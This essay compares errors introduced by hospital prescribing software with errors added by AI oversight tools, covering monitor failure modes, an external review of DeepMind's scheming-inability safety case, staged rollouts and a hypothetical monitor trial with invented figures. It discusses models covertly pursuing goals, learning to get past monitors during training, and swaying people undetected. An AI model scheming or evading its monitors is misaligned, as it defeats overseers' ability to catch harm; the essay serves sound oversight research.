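Designers can sometimes choose which type of failure they get. If a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions crashes, the agent can either stop, causing an outage that people will notice, or carry on unmonitored, which avoids the outage but creates a silent failure. Cloudflare had a second outage on December 5, 2025, which began while it was trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw. Afterward, it said that its software would respond to a bad configuration file by logging the error and either returning to a known good state or letting traffic through without a score.

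That makes sense for a website, where turning everyone away usually does more harm than letting in some bots for an hour. But in a test of an unreleased model's hacking skills, a pause barely inconveniences the tester, while an unmonitored agent might attack a stranger's systems. If a customer's agent is halfway through a database update, either pausing it or letting it continue unmonitored could do damage.

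## How far does the comparison with medicine hold, and how can a lab find the errors its tools add?

Researchers know that hospital software adds errors because they have compared similar work with and without it. AI developers have published incident reports and a few experiments, but very few such comparisons. A lab that wants to know whether its tools add errors has to decide how much of the medical evidence applies to them and what to measure for itself.

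### Where the comparison is strong

The medical findings about attention are the most likely to carry over to AI labs, because people are the reviewers in both fields. Findings about a particular drop-down menu are much less useful to a lab. Medical students, radiologists and trained physicians, working on quite different tasks, all did worse when a tool gave them wrong advice, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

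Reviewers in medicine and AI oversight both look for rare events, but the events are probably rarer in AI oversight. In the before-and-after study by Westbrook and colleagues, the Sydney wards averaged one serious prescribing error for every four admissions while they still prescribed on paper. A programmer may go months without seeing an agent try something destructive. People are bad at watching for things that almost never happen, so they are more likely to assume all is well when a tool raises no alert, which makes facilitated errors more likely in a lab.

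Time pressure has similar effects in nursing and software development. Dutch nurses with many patients used more workarounds, and developers at a company that doubled its output approved about twice as many changes without comment.

Organizations in both fields also adopt safety software partly to satisfy others. US hospitals received federal payments for adopting certified record systems, and AI developers use test results to justify releasing a model. Managers may then rely on the certificate or the score without checking how well the safeguard works in daily use.

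### The oversight that DeepMind assumed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for flaws in it (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

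DeepMind bases part of its argument on a comparison with human employees. It argues that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm to or through the company unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. An AI model under comparable oversight would therefore need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked that ability.

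The reviewers found that DeepMind had assumed the first step. DeepMind labeled its supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the paper contained only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. The paper did not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, how quickly anyone could step in or how they would shut the model down.

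Barrett and colleagues offer counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues also cite the CrowdStrike crash. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show how often oversight would stop a saboteur, but a saboteur could make a harmful change look like an honest mistake.

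DeepMind's own tests also gave some reason for doubt. In one, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, though time pressure on participants might explain some of that.

DeepMind had listed many of the objections itself, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. If it was only research, nobody dropped a precaution because of it, but if managers relied on it to give the model more freedom, the resulting mistakes would be facilitated errors.

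### Where the comparison is weaker

A model can learn to get past a monitor during training, whereas a drug interaction stays the same after a hospital installs software to catch it. This makes facilitated errors more likely with AI, because people go on trusting the monitor after it has stopped working. The difference is limited, though, because prescribing software checks doctors' orders, and doctors adapt too, as they did when a four-hour target led them to give antibiotics to patients without pneumonia. A lab can also keep a monitor's verdicts out of training, but a hospital can't keep doctors from learning which alerts to ignore.

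An AI reviewer may be a copy or close relative of the model it reviews, so it can share that model's blind spots. A pharmacist and a doctor can misread the same screen, but they have different training and don't make identical mistakes. Barrett and colleagues warn that many instances of one model can fail in the same way at once. They also describe a circular dependence in which AI systems help write the monitors, evaluations and logging software that will later oversee AI, so the oversight is no longer independent.

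This circularity can cause trouble even if no model is scheming. Suppose a model writes a monitor for deleted files and overlooks deletions made through a database command. The same model then writes the monitor's tests and overlooks them again, so the monitor passes. An engineer who used to read the commands stops reading them. Shared blind spots therefore make facilitated errors more likely. The argument is theoretical, but AI was already writing about 90% of the code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. Shared blind spots are easier to correct in one respect, because one fix reaches every copy of a model, while a hospital has to train new junior doctors every year.

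AI activity is much larger in volume than prescribing, which can make a tool either less or more likely to add errors. Pharmacists in Philadelphia reviewed every order, but nobody could read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. When people could never have done a check themselves, a tool can't displace it, so the tool doesn't add the errors it misses. Volume makes facilitated errors more likely when people used to read everything and now read only what a tool selects, because one badly chosen threshold can then affect millions of cases.

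Finally, hospitals can count injured patients, while most AI misconduct produces no comparable injury to count. This lets facilitated errors go on for longer, though it doesn't in itself make them more frequent. Even in medicine, injuries are often too rare to be a useful measure of errors. The trial in the Australian children's hospital found 40 harmful errors in about 26,000 orders, and researchers had to rely mainly on pharmacists' judgments of which orders were wrong. A lab can count wrong approvals and wrong blocks in the same way. It also has an advantage over hospitals because it can log each action an agent takes and repeat the task under different conditions.

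### Simulated orders in live hospitals

US hospitals can test their prescribing software with a tool that the Leapfrog Group runs. Staff enter fictitious patients into the hospital's working record system, and a clinician places orders for them, including dangerous ones. Most of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The clinician records whether the software warns about or blocks each order, and the score is the share of dangerous orders it detects. Most hospitals finish the test in two or three hours.

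Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analyzed test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. By 2018 the software caught 98.4% of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2% of those that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. The number of hospitals taking the test grew more than tenfold, so the two averages come partly from different hospitals. The hospitals that volunteered probably also cared more about safety than those that didn't.

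*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2013 study found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every 5% increase in the score. That effect is too large to be a general rule. If the 5% means percentage points and the effect holds nationally, the rise in scores between 2009 and 2018 would have prevented almost three quarters of such injuries. High-scoring hospitals probably differed in other ways too.

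Co and colleagues also tested Medi-Span, a widely used database of drug rules, before any hospital had changed its settings. With every alert turned on, it caught 94% of the dangerous orders. The 358 hospitals that used it caught an average of 61.1% to 68.8%, depending on the year, and individual hospitals in 2018 caught between 24.2% and 100%. Which record system a hospital used explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so the researchers attributed most of it to how each hospital had set up its software.

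The 94% version would show clinicians many more alerts, so it isn't necessarily the best one. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the paper's recommendation that hospitals turn on more types of decision support suits that company. In one category, orders to give a drug by the wrong route, hospitals scored 95.3% and the original product scored 50%. Some hospitals needed no alert because they had removed the dangerous option, letting doctors order vincristine, a cancer drug, only into a vein and not into the spine.

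An AI monitor's score on a benchmark is like Medi-Span's 94%. To find out how well the monitor works in practice, a lab would send simulated dangerous actions through its working pipeline, with the thresholds, standing approvals and reviewers it uses. Co and colleagues recommend testing AI prescribing tools in live hospitals at least once a year.

The hospital test mainly finds errors that the software misses. It also includes harmless orders and disqualifies a hospital whose software raises too many alerts on them, but this happens to fewer than 1% of hospitals a year and doesn't affect the other hospitals' scores. The test can't show whether a clinician would have caught a dangerous order without the software. A lab should therefore report false blocks as a separate score and use other methods to find out what people would have done without the tool.

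### Causes, staged rollouts and observation

Incident reports are more useful when reviewers work out how the tool contributed. In *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024), two pharmacists reviewed 1,696 prescribing errors from the children's hospital and traced the software's role in them, again using a test copy. They counted an error as technology-related only if it would have been unlikely or impossible on paper, so errors that the software only failed to catch did not qualify.

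The result is a classification with six causes and one contributing factor. The table pairs each with a hypothetical equivalent in AI oversight.

| In prescribing software | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Wrong configuration or malfunction | A monitor searches for a tool's old name |
| Wrong patient's record | A reviewer enters a verdict on the wrong session |
| Wrong choice from a list | A user clicks "always allow" instead of "allow once" |
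| Mistake in an order written from scratch | An engineer mistypes an alarm threshold |
| Mistake in editing a prefilled order, or failure to edit it | A team keeps a scoring prompt written for an older model |
| New way of working | A reviewer clears a flag without opening a colleague's notes on it |
| Two systems in use at once | An agent moves between two platforms, and each team thinks the other is monitoring it |

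The pharmacists independently judged a sample of 231 errors and agreed well on which were technology-related and what had caused them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79 for the first judgment and 0.80 for the second. About a quarter of the technology-related errors had more than one cause. Some disagreements arose because a reviewer had read too little of the record. For example, one reviewer blamed the software for a dose based on the wrong weight, but the doctor had accurately copied an out-of-date weight from the emergency department's notes.

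Coding error reports can't correct for errors that people don't report. *Patterns of medication errors across therapeutic drug classes*, an analysis of voluntary reports at a Saudi hospital, notes that such data describe the errors people reported, not how often errors occur. A lab could supplement reports by searching for approvals that users reverse within minutes, a method modeled on the retract-and-reorder measure.

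A staged rollout provides a comparison that error reports lack. When Westbrook and colleagues randomized the order in which the children's hospital's wards adopted prescribing software, wrong-route errors rose by 65% in the first 70 days. A year later, they were 56% below the rate with paper prescribing. When the researchers interviewed staff six months after the switch, many early complaints had disappeared, but staff described new kinds of error, such as choosing the wrong item from a menu.

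The same study has some evidence against the idea that people stop checking. Staff had noticed 9.3% of the prescribing errors when prescriptions were on paper, 15.4% in the first 70 days with the software and 17.3% after a year. But the increase might only mean that electronic records preserve more signs that someone noticed an error.

Some added errors become visible only when a researcher watches people work. In *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2014) openly observed two surgical intensive care units and reviewed patients' charts, looking for errors in prescribing, giving and documenting drugs. An observer can see a spare barcode taped to a doorjamb, but a scanner's log records a scan of it as correct. In a lab, an observer could sit with reviewers and note which flags they open, how long they read and what they no longer check. People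 probably take more care while someone is watching, so the error counts would tend to be too low.

### A trial of a new monitor

Suppose a lab has 40 teams that use coding agents, and engineers already review the agents' work. The lab randomly chooses 20 teams to get a new monitor that flags attempts to send data outside the company. Teams that share reviewers go into the same half, so that habits don't spread between the halves.

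Over eight weeks, the lab plants ten harmful-looking actions and ten harmless look-alikes in each team's work. Half of the harmful-looking actions are the kind the monitor targets, and the rest are other problems, such as an agent disabling a failing test. Each action looks real but can't do any damage. The lab has people or another company's model write the cases, so that the cases don't share the monitor's blind spots. Staff know that the lab is planting cases but not when. The cases have to be rare, since people who expect a threat in every session will read more carefully than usual.

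An action counts as missed if nobody stops or reports it within a day. A workaround is any attempt to avoid the usual review, such as running an agent from a personal account. Observers look for these in both halves, because logs may not show them. The results below are invented.

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Planted data transfers missed | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
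| Other planted harms missed | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Harmless look-alikes blocked | 2 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Observed work sessions with a workaround | 10 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |

The monitor prevents 30 misses and adds 15, so total misses fall from 70 to 55. It also causes ten extra false blocks and 30 extra sessions with workarounds. A lab that looked only at total misses would call the monitor a success without seeing the problems it added.

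Whether the monitor reduces misses in real use depends on how common each kind of harm is. If a is the share of harmful actions that are data transfers, the monitor prevents 0.30a misses per harmful action and adds 0.15(1 − a), so it reduces total misses only if a is above one third. The lab chose the mix of planted cases, so it would have to estimate a from past incidents or random checks.

To find out why the other misses increased, the lab can also run the monitor in the first half without showing anyone its flags. If the monitor would have flagged almost none of the other harms, people must have caught most of those that were stopped. They caught 70 of 100 without seeing the flags and 55 of 100 when they could see them, which suggests that they checked less carefully with the monitor.

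This trial is a little too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the 15-point increase. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. But cases within a team tend to have similar outcomes. With five such cases per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4. The interval then runs from about −1 to 31 points, which includes zero. The lab would need more teams or a longer trial.

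Someone outside the trial should watch both halves for real emergencies and have the power to stop it, as the ethics board did in the Philadelphia warfarin trial. After eight weeks the other teams get the monitor too, and the lab repeats the planted cases a year later, when the teams are used to the monitor.

### What rules and frameworks require

None of the rules and frameworks described here requires a count of the errors that oversight adds. The closest is ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, which has a clause headed "Risks arising from risk control measures" (ISO 2019, contents list). BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that manufacturers must check that their safety measures don't introduce new risks or affect existing ones. They don't have to measure how often any added hazards cause errors.

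Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state, for example with a stop button. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse with flawed advice.

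For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing. Separate verification is sensible because two checkers who rely on each other can do worse than one careful checker. But the article doesn't require anyone to test whether the second check helps.

These rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the deadlines partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it may not apply to a lab's monitoring of its own coding agents.

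Voluntary frameworks come closer to the idea of added error, but don't include a way to measure it. At the most demanding level of oversight that Gaube and colleagues define, people reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks from their own interventions. That would require measuring both, but the framework is a non-binding research proposal. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give outside reviewers a log of hazards, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls were in use. This would help reviewers find added errors, but the list doesn't include a comparison of work with and without a control.

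US hospitals don't have to count the errors their software adds, either. Since 2022, Medicare has required them to confirm each year that they have reviewed a set of federal safety guides for electronic records. *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience*, which describes the 2025 edition, explains how a hospital can estimate the percentage of recommended practices it has adopted. A hospital could reach a high percentage without knowing how many wrong-patient orders its screens cause.

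Europe's technical standards could still cover the errors that AI safeguards add. CEN/CENELEC's draft *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* would have AI providers identify hazards, control the risks and monitor how well the controls work. The public could comment on it until 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). If the final version includes a requirement like the one for medical devices, providers of high-risk AI will at least have to look for risks that their safeguards create.
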